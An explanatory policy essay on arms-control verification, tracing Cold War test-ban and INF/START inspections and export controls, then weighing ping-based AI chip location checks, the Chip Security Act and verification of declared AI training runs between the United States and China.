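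Some AI data centers are hard to identify in satellite images. Standard Amazon data centers can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, and many small sites could add up to a significant total. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Huawei's own documents helped identify Horinger as an AI site, but a government that wanted to hide a site would not publish such documents.

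Images also can't show who is using the chips or what for. Companies often rent computing capacity under secret contracts, so the owner of a building may not be the one using the chips inside. The fans would turn the same way whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

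## Will the monitored side accept the tool? On-site inspection from 1963 to New START

An inspector usually has to go inside a building to find out who is using it and for what, and the owner has to agree. From 1958 to 1963 American and Soviet negotiators argued over how often inspectors could visit the site of a suspected bomb test, and never settled on a number. But in July 1988 American inspectors took up posts at the gate of a Soviet missile factory and stayed for years.

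### Two or three visits a year, or eight to ten

The Western governments wanted technical rules to decide which underground events inspectors could visit, while the Soviet government wanted to set the number of visits politically. In February 1960 the United States proposed inspecting about 30 percent of unidentified events, which it expected to mean some twenty visits a year to the Soviet Union. By the next spring the Soviet government was offering three. Richards and Zavales report that after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy asked for eight to ten visits and Khrushchev offered two or three.

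The American figure fell partly because Project Vela had found fewer suspicious earthquakes than expected. By August 1962 its data suggested that only 10 to 15 events a year in the Soviet Union would be above magnitude 4.75 and remain unidentified. If there were twelve such events and one was a bomb, inspectors who visited three at random would have a one in four chance of reaching the right site. Nine visits would raise that to three in four, though the inspectors would still have to find evidence at the site.

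Seismologists later learned to identify nearly all events of that size from a distance, so even the Soviet quota might have been enough, but negotiators in 1963 couldn't count on that advance.

Moscow said it objected to inspections because the West could use them to spy, and it rejected an American draft treaty on that ground in August 1962. Some American planning would not have reassured Moscow. In 1960 a study for the Department of Defense estimated that 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. The plan called for the United States to build large airfields there. The study horrified Secretary of State Christian Herter, and within weeks the US government declared it invalid.

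### The black boxes

Three American and three Soviet scientists suggested a way around the problem at a 1962 meeting in London of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament. Each country would host sealed seismic stations, known as black boxes, that recorded automatically without foreign staff.

The Soviet government took up the idea that November, suggested three sites, and was willing to let international personnel help install the boxes. But it wanted the boxes to replace on-site inspections, while Washington wanted both. Nearby seismographs would reduce the number of suspicious events, but they can't detect a drill hole or radioactive gas in the ground, so they aren't enough to resolve the remaining cases.

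The two governments then held private talks in the United States, where they exchanged data on background noise and accepted or rejected each other's sites. American officials thought as few as seven boxes might be enough. When the talks ended on January 31, 1963, the Soviet government would accept only three. No one yet had a good way to authenticate data from a sealed box on a rival's territory, a problem Gustavus Simmons later worked on.

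Richards and Zavales think a complete ban would have lacked the votes in the Senate even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections. In July 1963 the American delegation took the seismologist Frank Press to Moscow, but its hosts said every Soviet seismologist was out of town or otherwise unavailable. The partial ban the governments agreed to that month contained no verification provisions.

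### An offer Washington did not want accepted

In March 1987 the Reagan administration proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on medium-range missiles. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, reports that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting. When Secretary of State George Shultz raised verification in Moscow that April, Gorbachev offered more than the United States was prepared for.

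By then, American officials were thinking about inspections of their own factories. Shultz told reporters in March that verification was easy to talk about, but "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter" (Los Angeles Times (1987)). One plan under consideration would have stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country and allowed challenge inspections at two hours' notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reports that Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, said the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American plants was dividing US intelligence agencies.

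That August, American negotiators dropped most of the demand. According to Time, the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted it because they feared Moscow would agree. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association said, "Nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be." The White House said it no longer needed such strict checks, because a worldwide ban would leave no missile factories or launch sites to inspect.

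Maynard Glitman, who led the American delegation in Geneva, described the difficulty in an oral history from ADST (2016), which records diplomats' recollections. His side would think of a way to cheat, write a rule against it, and then find a way around the rule. A White House official called this the "Fruit Loops problem", because the American proposal would have let Soviet inspectors demand access to a breakfast cereal factory.

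Glitman doubted that the Soviets meant to carry out everything they offered, and thought they were making the offers for propaganda. Records published by the National Security Archive suggest otherwise, since Gorbachev made at least one of these offers to Shultz in private. Washington withdrew its demand before anyone could find out whether the Soviets would do what they had offered.

The United States accepted weaker verification to protect its own secrets, much as the Soviet Union had refused stronger verification in 1962. The CIA's deputy director later told senators that the treaty's inspections could not guarantee that no missile was hidden somewhere on Soviet territory (CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). Better instruments would not have changed that.

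### At the factory gates

The INF Treaty let each country keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km northeast of Moscow, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. The inspectors could patrol the fence and check what came out, but they couldn't enter the plant.

FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official American history, explains why Votkinsk was the harder case. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 cm.

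Eight times a year, American inspectors could have a canister opened at one end to look at the missile inside. Glitman recalled that sampling experts thought this gave a fairly good chance of catching a banned missile. The chance depended on how many banned missiles the plant shipped. If it shipped 80 canisters in a year and eight held SS-20s, eight random openings would have about a 59 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one canister held an SS-20, the chance would be 10 percent. The openings were therefore more likely to expose a production program than a single smuggled missile.

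The plant at Magna had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. In a typical week 400 to 500 vehicles came and went, and any vehicle large enough to carry the missile's first stage had to stop at the Soviet inspection area. At first the inspectors checked the cargo with a tape measure and a measuring rod.

Each side supplied the equipment its inspectors used, and the host had some way to check it:

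| Equipment | Supplied by | How the host checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, traffic gates and infrared profilers at Votkinsk | United States | Soviet engineers prepared the site and helped with installation |
| Monitoring building and booths at Magna | Soviet Union | American officials inspected them at the airport |
| Neutron detectors for missile bases | United States | Soviet escorts confirmed the reference readings and recorded later ones |
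| CargoScan X-ray machine at Votkinsk | United States | Soviet officials had to approve its documents, hardware and procedures |

### Three warheads or one

The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister in the field might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. Warheads give off fast neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a detector outside the canister.

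In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. According to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, later inspections used these readings as benchmarks, and both sides recorded and processed the data. A canister passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. Otherwise the host had to open it. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings.

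Suppose the SS-25 benchmark was 100 counts. A canister that gave 80 or 140 would pass, while three similar warheads would give about 300. The gap was so wide that the inspectors needed only a crude measurement, which revealed little about how the Soviets built their warheads. A host could have tried to lower the count with shielding, but the inspectors might have picked that canister to open.

This was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear parts, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Radiation detection in treaty verification*. Each side used its full quota of 60 short-notice inspections in the first three years.

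### The railcar that left unscanned

CargoScan was supposed to check every railcar carrying a missile out of Votkinsk by measuring the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Accounts differ on where the idea came from. According to the official history, Soviet negotiators proposed imaging devices that would not damage the missile. Glitman remembered half-jokingly suggesting an X-ray machine, and a scientist replying that one strong enough would cook everything from Votkinsk to the Urals. The negotiators wrote CargoScan into the treaty before it existed.

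American engineers had to build the X-ray system, and Soviet engineers constructed a building for it, a rail spur and a shielding wall. The two sides agreed on the system's requirements and installation in December 1989. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared it ready.

The Soviets disagreed. FAS lists their concerns as the storage of images on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), Justin Lifflander, who worked there as an inspector, adds that they worried about the effect on the missile's solid fuel and about what design details the X-rays might reveal. Certification is meant to settle such concerns, but the two sides had not settled them before the machine was at the gate.

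On March 1 a missile railcar came out of the factory, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a nearby building, where they watched it together for eight days while their governments talked. Lifflander recalls the guards putting their rifles on the floor and throwing a foam football with the inspectors. The factory's managers were less relaxed because the Defense Ministry would fine them for late deliveries.

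On March 9 the Soviets announced that the railcar was leaving. They opened the canister at the American commander's request, and the inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages. It was apparently an SS-25. That railcar and two more left unscanned that day. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and worked out changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the agreed rules. By the end of March it was scanning railcars. The quick settlement suggests that the objections were mostly genuine, since a government hiding SS-20s would have had little reason to open the canister or accept the modified machine.

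The dispute also shows the limits of a treaty right when the host controls the railway. The United States had a signed agreement and a working machine, but the missiles still left. The Americans lost little evidence through the delay because they could open the canister instead, and they classed the incident as an "ambiguity" in the treaty rather than a violation.

### Thirty years of the same detector

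The 1991 START treaty kept inspectors at Votkinsk but did not allow X-ray imaging. According to DTRA, the Pentagon agency responsible for American inspections, the monitors measured each canister, looked inside and recorded a number inscribed on each missile.

The neutron detectors lasted much longer. An agreement of START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which dealt with the treaty's practical problems, specifies two detectors designed by Sandia. Both slow neutrons with polyethylene, then register them with helium-3 gas. Before their first inspection with the equipment, inspectors had to give the host one of almost every item to buy or examine (US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*). The host could therefore check for itself what was inside.

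Under New START, which took effect in 2011, inspectors used the same equipment for a different job. They counted the warheads on a missile, and if the host said an object was not nuclear, they could check that it gave off no unusual neutrons. By then Sandia's staff were calling retired suppliers for spare parts. They built a lighter version and ran about a thousand tests. In one, they rolled a detector down a steep hill in its case, and it still gave accurate readings. Russian specialists examined the new equipment for 30 days as part of the approval process, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*.

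An American weapons laboratory designed these detectors to inspect the missiles of a rival, the Soviet Union. The Soviet and later Russian governments did not help design them, but they examined the hardware, shared the readings, and accepted the detectors for three decades. This arrangement takes less effort than full joint development, and it worked for an instrument simple enough for the host to understand completely.

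### How the inspections stopped

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, fewer than START had. The two countries carried out 328 before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and inspections had still not resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Ritter (2022) recounts that Russia formally barred American inspectors that August, saying the United States was demanding access to Russian sites while denying Russians access to American ones. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, although both governments said they would keep to its numerical limits.

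The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Russia had offered to keep the main limits, that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

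The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that did not bring inspectors back. The instruments could probably be used again fairly quickly, but the people are harder to replace. Mayhew and colleagues warn that experience in negotiating such inspections could be lost as the people who have it retire, and they recommend reviving cooperation between weapons laboratories.

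### When the inspectors really were spying

The Soviet fear of 1962 came true in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's forbidden weapons. It borrowed many of its inspectors from governments and relied on those governments for intelligence. From the mid-1990s it listened to Iraqi communications to learn how officials were hiding material. Scott Ritter, who had been an inspector at Votkinsk, helped organize the eavesdropping and later described it in public.

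In January 1999 American officials told the New York Times that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams of UNSCOM, the UN commission overseeing Iraq's disarmament. That March the Washington Post reported, citing government employees and documents, that US intelligence had used the teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM. Technicians had hidden the listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' remote cameras, which Iraq had accepted only for monitoring its disarmament.

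What Washington did with the information is less clear. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and their targets included security units that inspectors had studied. Some observers concluded that the targets had been chosen partly with information from the inspections, but the public record doesn't show how much of the targeting information came from the eavesdropping and how much from satellites or other sources.

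The effect on access is hard to isolate too. Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, when it had real weapons programs to conceal and long before the reported eavesdropping. In late 1997 it accused the American inspectors of spying and expelled them, then stopped cooperating altogether in 1998. UNSCOM withdrew just before the bombing and never returned. The revelations came afterward, so they can't have caused the break, but they made Iraq's accusation credible and the commission harder for other governments to defend.

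Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors directly. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, said he would accept intelligence from governments but give them none in return. UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002, under the threat of an American invasion. Neither commission had had inspectors in the country for almost four years before that.

### Better methods or better relations?

Much of what inspectors did at Votkinsk and Magna would have been possible in 1963. They walked along fences, stopped vehicles, measured crates and looked inside them. The newer instruments came after the political decision to allow inspection. The two governments signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, took the neutron benchmarks in 1989 and started using CargoScan in 1990. New START's inspections stopped when Sandia's improved detectors were only about two years old, first because of the COVID-19 pandemic and then because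 of the war in Ukraine.

This timing suggests that relations between the governments determined whether inspections happened. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) similarly finds that success in resolving disputes under three American-Soviet treaties often depended more on politics than on technology. Technical fixes helped most when both sides wanted to avoid a quarrel, as they did over CargoScan.

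Relations could improve without the two governments trusting each other. In 1987 Reagan was still condemning Soviet conduct in Afghanistan while his negotiators worked on the treaty, but each government wanted the agreement enough to let some inspectors in.

Suspicion did improve the methods in two ways. Inspectors had neutron detectors and an X-ray machine as well as tape measures because of the fear that an SS-20 might be hidden in an SS-25 canister. Seismic research funded because of the rivalry had also helped to reduce the American demand from about twenty inspections to eight or ten by the end of 1962. This brought the two sides closer without any change in Soviet policy, but not close enough for agreement. The largest step was Moscow's acceptance of foreign inspectors at its missile plants and bases, and no comparable improvement in the tools preceded it.

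## Can tools built to deny also reassure? Export tracking and AI chip location

American inspectors needed Moscow's consent to stand at the gate in Votkinsk. Throughout the Cold War, the West also tracked its goods through its own ports to keep them out of Soviet hands, which required no Soviet consent. Because export tracking is meant to deny a rival something, the governments that run it have no reason to explain it to the rival or prove anything to it. The United States is now close to requiring a similar system for AI chips. Some supporters of a future AI treaty hope to reuse parts of that system, but China's government was objecting to chip tracking before any law required it.

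### Certificates and milling machines

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. The members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and each government licensed its own exporters. Selling the most sensitive goods to a communist country required an exception, which any member could veto.

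Checks on sales within the West relied mainly on two documents. Before the sale, the buyer got an import certificate from its government and promised not to send the goods elsewhere without permission. After delivery, customs officers in the buyer's country could certify that the goods had arrived. The United States also sent officials to check some buyers before granting a license, or to look for the goods afterward.

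The documents could show that a shipment had reached the declared buyer, but not what the buyer did next. In November 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized American VAX computers that had gone, on paper, to a company in South Africa but were on their way to the Soviet Union.

Exporters also evaded the controls by describing their goods falsely. In 1982 and 1983 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped four large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The export papers described simpler machines that CoCom allowed. An employee of the trading company that handled the sale wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985, but the Japanese authorities at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. The sale became public only in 1987. Analysts still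 disagree about how much damage it did, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

Much of what the West learned about evasion came from informants rather than export paperwork. In 1981 and 1982, a KGB officer named Vladimir Vetrov gave French intelligence thousands of pages on how his service acquired Western technology. The documents showed that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of it despite CoCom. They didn't show how much the Soviet Union would have bought openly without CoCom, so nobody has a reliable figure for what the controls prevented.

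CoCom closed in 1994. Two years later a looser group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took over much of its work, and Russia was a founding member. Members tell one another about arms deliveries and some of the exports they refuse. Export tracking therefore became a way for former enemies to inform each other only after their rivalry had faded. Membership also gave Russia a say in the rules, and since invading Ukraine it has used the group's consensus requirement to block many updates to the control lists.

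### A suppliers' list in the inspectors' hands

Nuclear export controls changed in a more useful way. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then agreed on common rules, which they published in 1978. The rules included a list of equipment that they would sell only to buyers that accepted IAEA safeguards.

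The suppliers' list identified what exporters should hold back, but it didn't give inspectors a right to know what companies had sold. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built much of its secret enrichment program with foreign equipment. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to states' safeguards agreements. A government with the protocol in force must report certain exports every quarter, giving the quantity, date and intended place of use. Most of the equipment covered is on the suppliers' list. The importing government must confirm the details if the agency asks.

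If one country reports exporting 500 specially designed centrifuge rotors to a factory in a country that has never declared an enrichment plant, the agency knows what to ask about and where to look. To hide the purchase from this check, the importer would need the exporting government to leave it out too. Export reports therefore help the agency check whether a state's declarations are complete, because they come from another government.

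This is a borderline case under the strict test of transfer, because the aim was still to stop the spread of weapons. But exporters had used the list to withhold equipment, and a neutral agency could now also use it to support a judgment that a country was keeping its promises, which benefited honest importers too.

The reports missed centrifuge parts made for the network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network had parts made in ordinary workshops in countries with weak export controls. In October 2003, Western governments acting on intelligence diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and found centrifuge parts made in Malaysia for Libya. No government had reported the parts as nuclear exports.

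The IAEA set up a unit in 2004 to study the network's purchases. It later asked governments to put it in touch with companies willing to share suspicious inquiries, including orders they had turned down. A refused order leaves no export to report, but requests to several companies for the same unusual part can reveal that somebody is trying to build something. Companies share this information voluntarily, so its coverage depends on which ones cooperate.

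### What a ten-millisecond reply proves

AI chips are harder to follow than centrifuges because companies legally ship them around the world in large numbers, and a working chip looks the same in Malaysia as in China. But a chip can help check its own location. In the ping-based method, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took.

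Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km a second, and each signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time / 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2, or 1,000 km, away. A smuggler might use a radio link, which is faster than fiber because radio waves in air travel at almost 300,000 km/s, and that would raise the limit to 1,500 km. If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply still rules out mainland China, because even the nearest part of Hainan, the large island off its southern coast, is almost 2,000 km away.

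With this method, a smuggler can't easily make a chip look closer to the server than it is. Slow equipment or deliberate delay only makes the chip look farther away. The smuggler can't record an answer beforehand because the number is random, and a decoy placed next to the server can't answer on its own because it lacks the key. If the decoy forwards the number to the real chip in China, the extra distance lengthens the response time. Ordinary congestion matters little, since one fast reply out of a hundred is enough.

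A server in Hanoi would need much better timing, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. Even at fiber speed, the reply would have to come back within about 1.4 milliseconds, and real cables rarely run straight. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to a reply in about a third of a millisecond at fiber speed. That accuracy is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building.

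The test fails if somebody extracts the key from the chip, because a copy near the server could then answer while the chip runs elsewhere. It also doesn't show where the chip goes after the reply or who is using it, and checking what the chip computes is a separate, harder problem. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips could all pass a location check. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

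A chip's failure to respond is also ambiguous. Suppose the system covers 100,000 chips. Smugglers have taken 200, which no longer respond, and about 1,000 others stop responding during a quarter because of repairs, storage or network faults. Officials would have to explain about 1,200 unresponsive chips, about five-sixths of which had not been smuggled.

This is why CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends physical inspections to investigate leads. CSET judged methods by how accurate, secure and repeatable they were, and by whether officials could verify the results. It rated pings and physical inspections above video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail in chips. The cost would be feasible but "non-trivial", and CSET thinks the method's shortcomings have been discussed too little.

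### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would have required companies such as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to include location technology in their chips before exporting them. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsored the bill, had wanted to go further, telling Reuters that chips without a proper license should also be unable to start up.

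The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026 that requires a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad but lets the Commerce Department choose which one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written statements from companies and pings as the options. Inspections suit data centers with no outside connection, because chips there can't answer a ping.

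Laiba Rehman, a campaigner for a halt to AI development who says she has no legal background, compared the committee's text with the original. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the committee doubled several deadlines:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after the act becomes law | 1 year |
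| Rules for reporting tampering or failed checks | 180 days | 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms the department finds appropriate | Required | Optional |

If Commerce uses all the time allowed, stronger mechanisms could be four years away. Rehman also objects to the text's call for "periodic" audits, since a company that knows when auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced and short-notice visits for the same reason.

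The reporting rule may matter more than the choice of mechanism. If a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, the company would have to tell the Commerce Department after a reasonable time for repairs. A smuggler therefore couldn't escape notice just by unplugging the chip.

On December 3, 2026, Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one the lawmakers needed, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the March provisions may change. One of the other bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip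 Security Act would help enforce that ban in the countries where Nvidia can still sell.

### Who says it can't work, and who would run it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* on November 12 that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the report. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine.

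Foster is promoting the bill, so his memory of an unrecorded conversation isn't strong evidence by itself. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software location checks are "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. The two sides may also mean different things by feasible. It is fairly easy to make a chip answer a ping, but harder to make this work on every exported chip against smugglers who may have a government's help, and the prototypes don't show that it can be done.

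On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require something similar of neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Those outside the United States would have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export control office. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses server data and communication delays, so it relies on the same physics as a ping.

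Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive told senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Given the timing, political pressure probably produced the requirement. In early November, Tom's Hardware had already relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring program to become official partners (*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

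Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as Epoch AI estimated for Huawei's Horinger data center alone. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no starting date for the new requirement. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it would be checking. CSET recommends that an outside body run the servers to avoid such conflicts of interest, and that a single organization track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales.

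### China's objections

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and to claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months earlier, and no chip had to comply with it.

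Nvidia denied the allegation within days, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and arguing that hackers could exploit any secret backdoor (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The denial fits what is publicly known, and the regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. But a manufacturer's denial is not certification, because a suspicious buyer cannot confirm it by examining the whole design.

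A few weeks after the summons, press reports said that American officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they suspected would end up in China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were reportedly inside the servers. They were not part of Nvidia's chips, and investigators had used the same method against smugglers of other goods for decades. Still, Chinese buyers who had just heard that American chips contained nothing secret now had a reason to check their shipments for trackers, as smugglers reportedly already did.

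Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 that August. In September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Security was only one possible motive. China also wants its companies to buy from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei, and accusing a foreign chip of having a backdoor could help justify replacing imports. Chinese officials also reportedly took offense when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

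By July 2026, Congress had moved to put the three chip bills in the defense bill, and China's government had responded by condemning the bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By December, according to Faisal, Nvidia had stopped selling its more advanced H200 to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue there, although it had earned $2.4 billion from weaker chips in the previous quarter.

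### Spare parts for a treaty?

The case for reuse is reasonable. Verifying an agreement to limit AI computing would require knowing where large numbers of chips are. If Congress makes exporters pay for hardware keys, timing servers and a procedure for investigating chips that don't respond, negotiators will be able to build on them. Rehman points to a provision that would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and thinks those records could help verify a treaty. Project Vela's seismology was useful to test ban negotiators in much the same way.

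But a location check in China would depend on a component that China's government had agreed to leave alone, whereas a seismograph in Norway works without Soviet consent. American lawmakers have also tied location checks to shutting chips off. Foster plans a stricter bill under which operators would need a license for advanced chips, and the chips couldn't connect until someone had verified the license. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a chip that another country can disable makes conflict more attractive to that country, just as an overly revealing sensor does. China would have good reason to refuse such a chip, even if it were willing to say where its chips were.

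The ping could be separated from the shutdown switch. China would then want to examine the chip's software, run some of the servers, and choose a signature method that cannot carry the hidden messages Gustavus Simmons found. The American plans give it none of those rights. Even CSET's trusted third party, though independent of Nvidia, would still depend on the US government because it would need certification from the Commerce Department.

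The act's coverage is also wrong for a treaty. It applies to American chips sent abroad, so it would miss Horinger, which runs on Huawei's chips, and Colossus 2, which is in Tennessee. A reciprocal agreement would have to include both, and American companies would then face the same questions about secrecy that Nvidia faced in Beijing.

This evidence suggests that the timing method can probably be reused, but the chips and servers built for export control probably can't. China's response to the 2025 bill suggests that building this hardware for denial first has made acceptance harder, though China's wish to replace American chips makes it hard to say how much. The nuclear suppliers' list avoided part of this problem because it put no foreign device inside the importer's plant. Even so, moving from the suppliers' published rules to the Additional Protocol took nineteen years and the discovery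 of Iraq's weapons program. The closest equivalent for chips is the register of locations and users, which a neutral body could compare with what governments declare. The March version of the act allows the Commerce Department to keep such a register but doesn't require it.

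## AI verification tools under competition between the United States and China

A neutral body could use a register of chip locations to find AI chips, but not to learn what they are computing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement that would require both kinds of information to verify. The United States and China could continue AI training runs (the long calculations that produce models) of any size, but they would have to declare runs above a set amount of computation in advance and let the other side monitor them.

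Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, thinks both governments might want a declaration requirement if neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A country that did expect a monopoly would gain little from giving warning. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further, proposing that a coalition led by the two countries restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Checking declarations requires most of the same tools as checking those restrictions.

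### How much computing can go missing?

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 a second, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that, so

time = 10^26 / (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

Epoch AI put Huawei's Horinger data center at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Working together, they would reach the threshold in about 36 days.

The same run takes about 69 million chip-hours however the owner spreads it out. Horinger supplies about 710 million chip-hours a year, so if its operator could not account for 10 percent of them, the gap could hide an entire undeclared run. Inspectors would need accounts from every large site, accurate to within a few percent.

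*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into checking what a country has declared and looking for what it hasn't. Checking declarations means confirming that the work is what the operator says it is and that the models have the properties claimed for them. The search for undeclared work covers unexplained use of known data centers and the existence of hidden ones. Harack and colleagues assume that companies will soon be able to split a run among many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, which would greatly widen this search.

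### What the chips and cables can reveal

In attestation, a chip produces a signed statement about what it is running. At startup, the chip loads only software with an approved signature. It then calculates a short fingerprint of the program and signs the fingerprint with a secret key stored in the hardware. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the declared program. Even a small change to the program would change the fingerprint.

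Some AI verification technology is already on sale. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, for example, runs approved code in a protected environment that hides the data from the other party. Scher and Thiergart note that two countries could use such a feature to test a model without exposing it, and to confirm that the tested model was the one in use. But they doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a well-resourced state.

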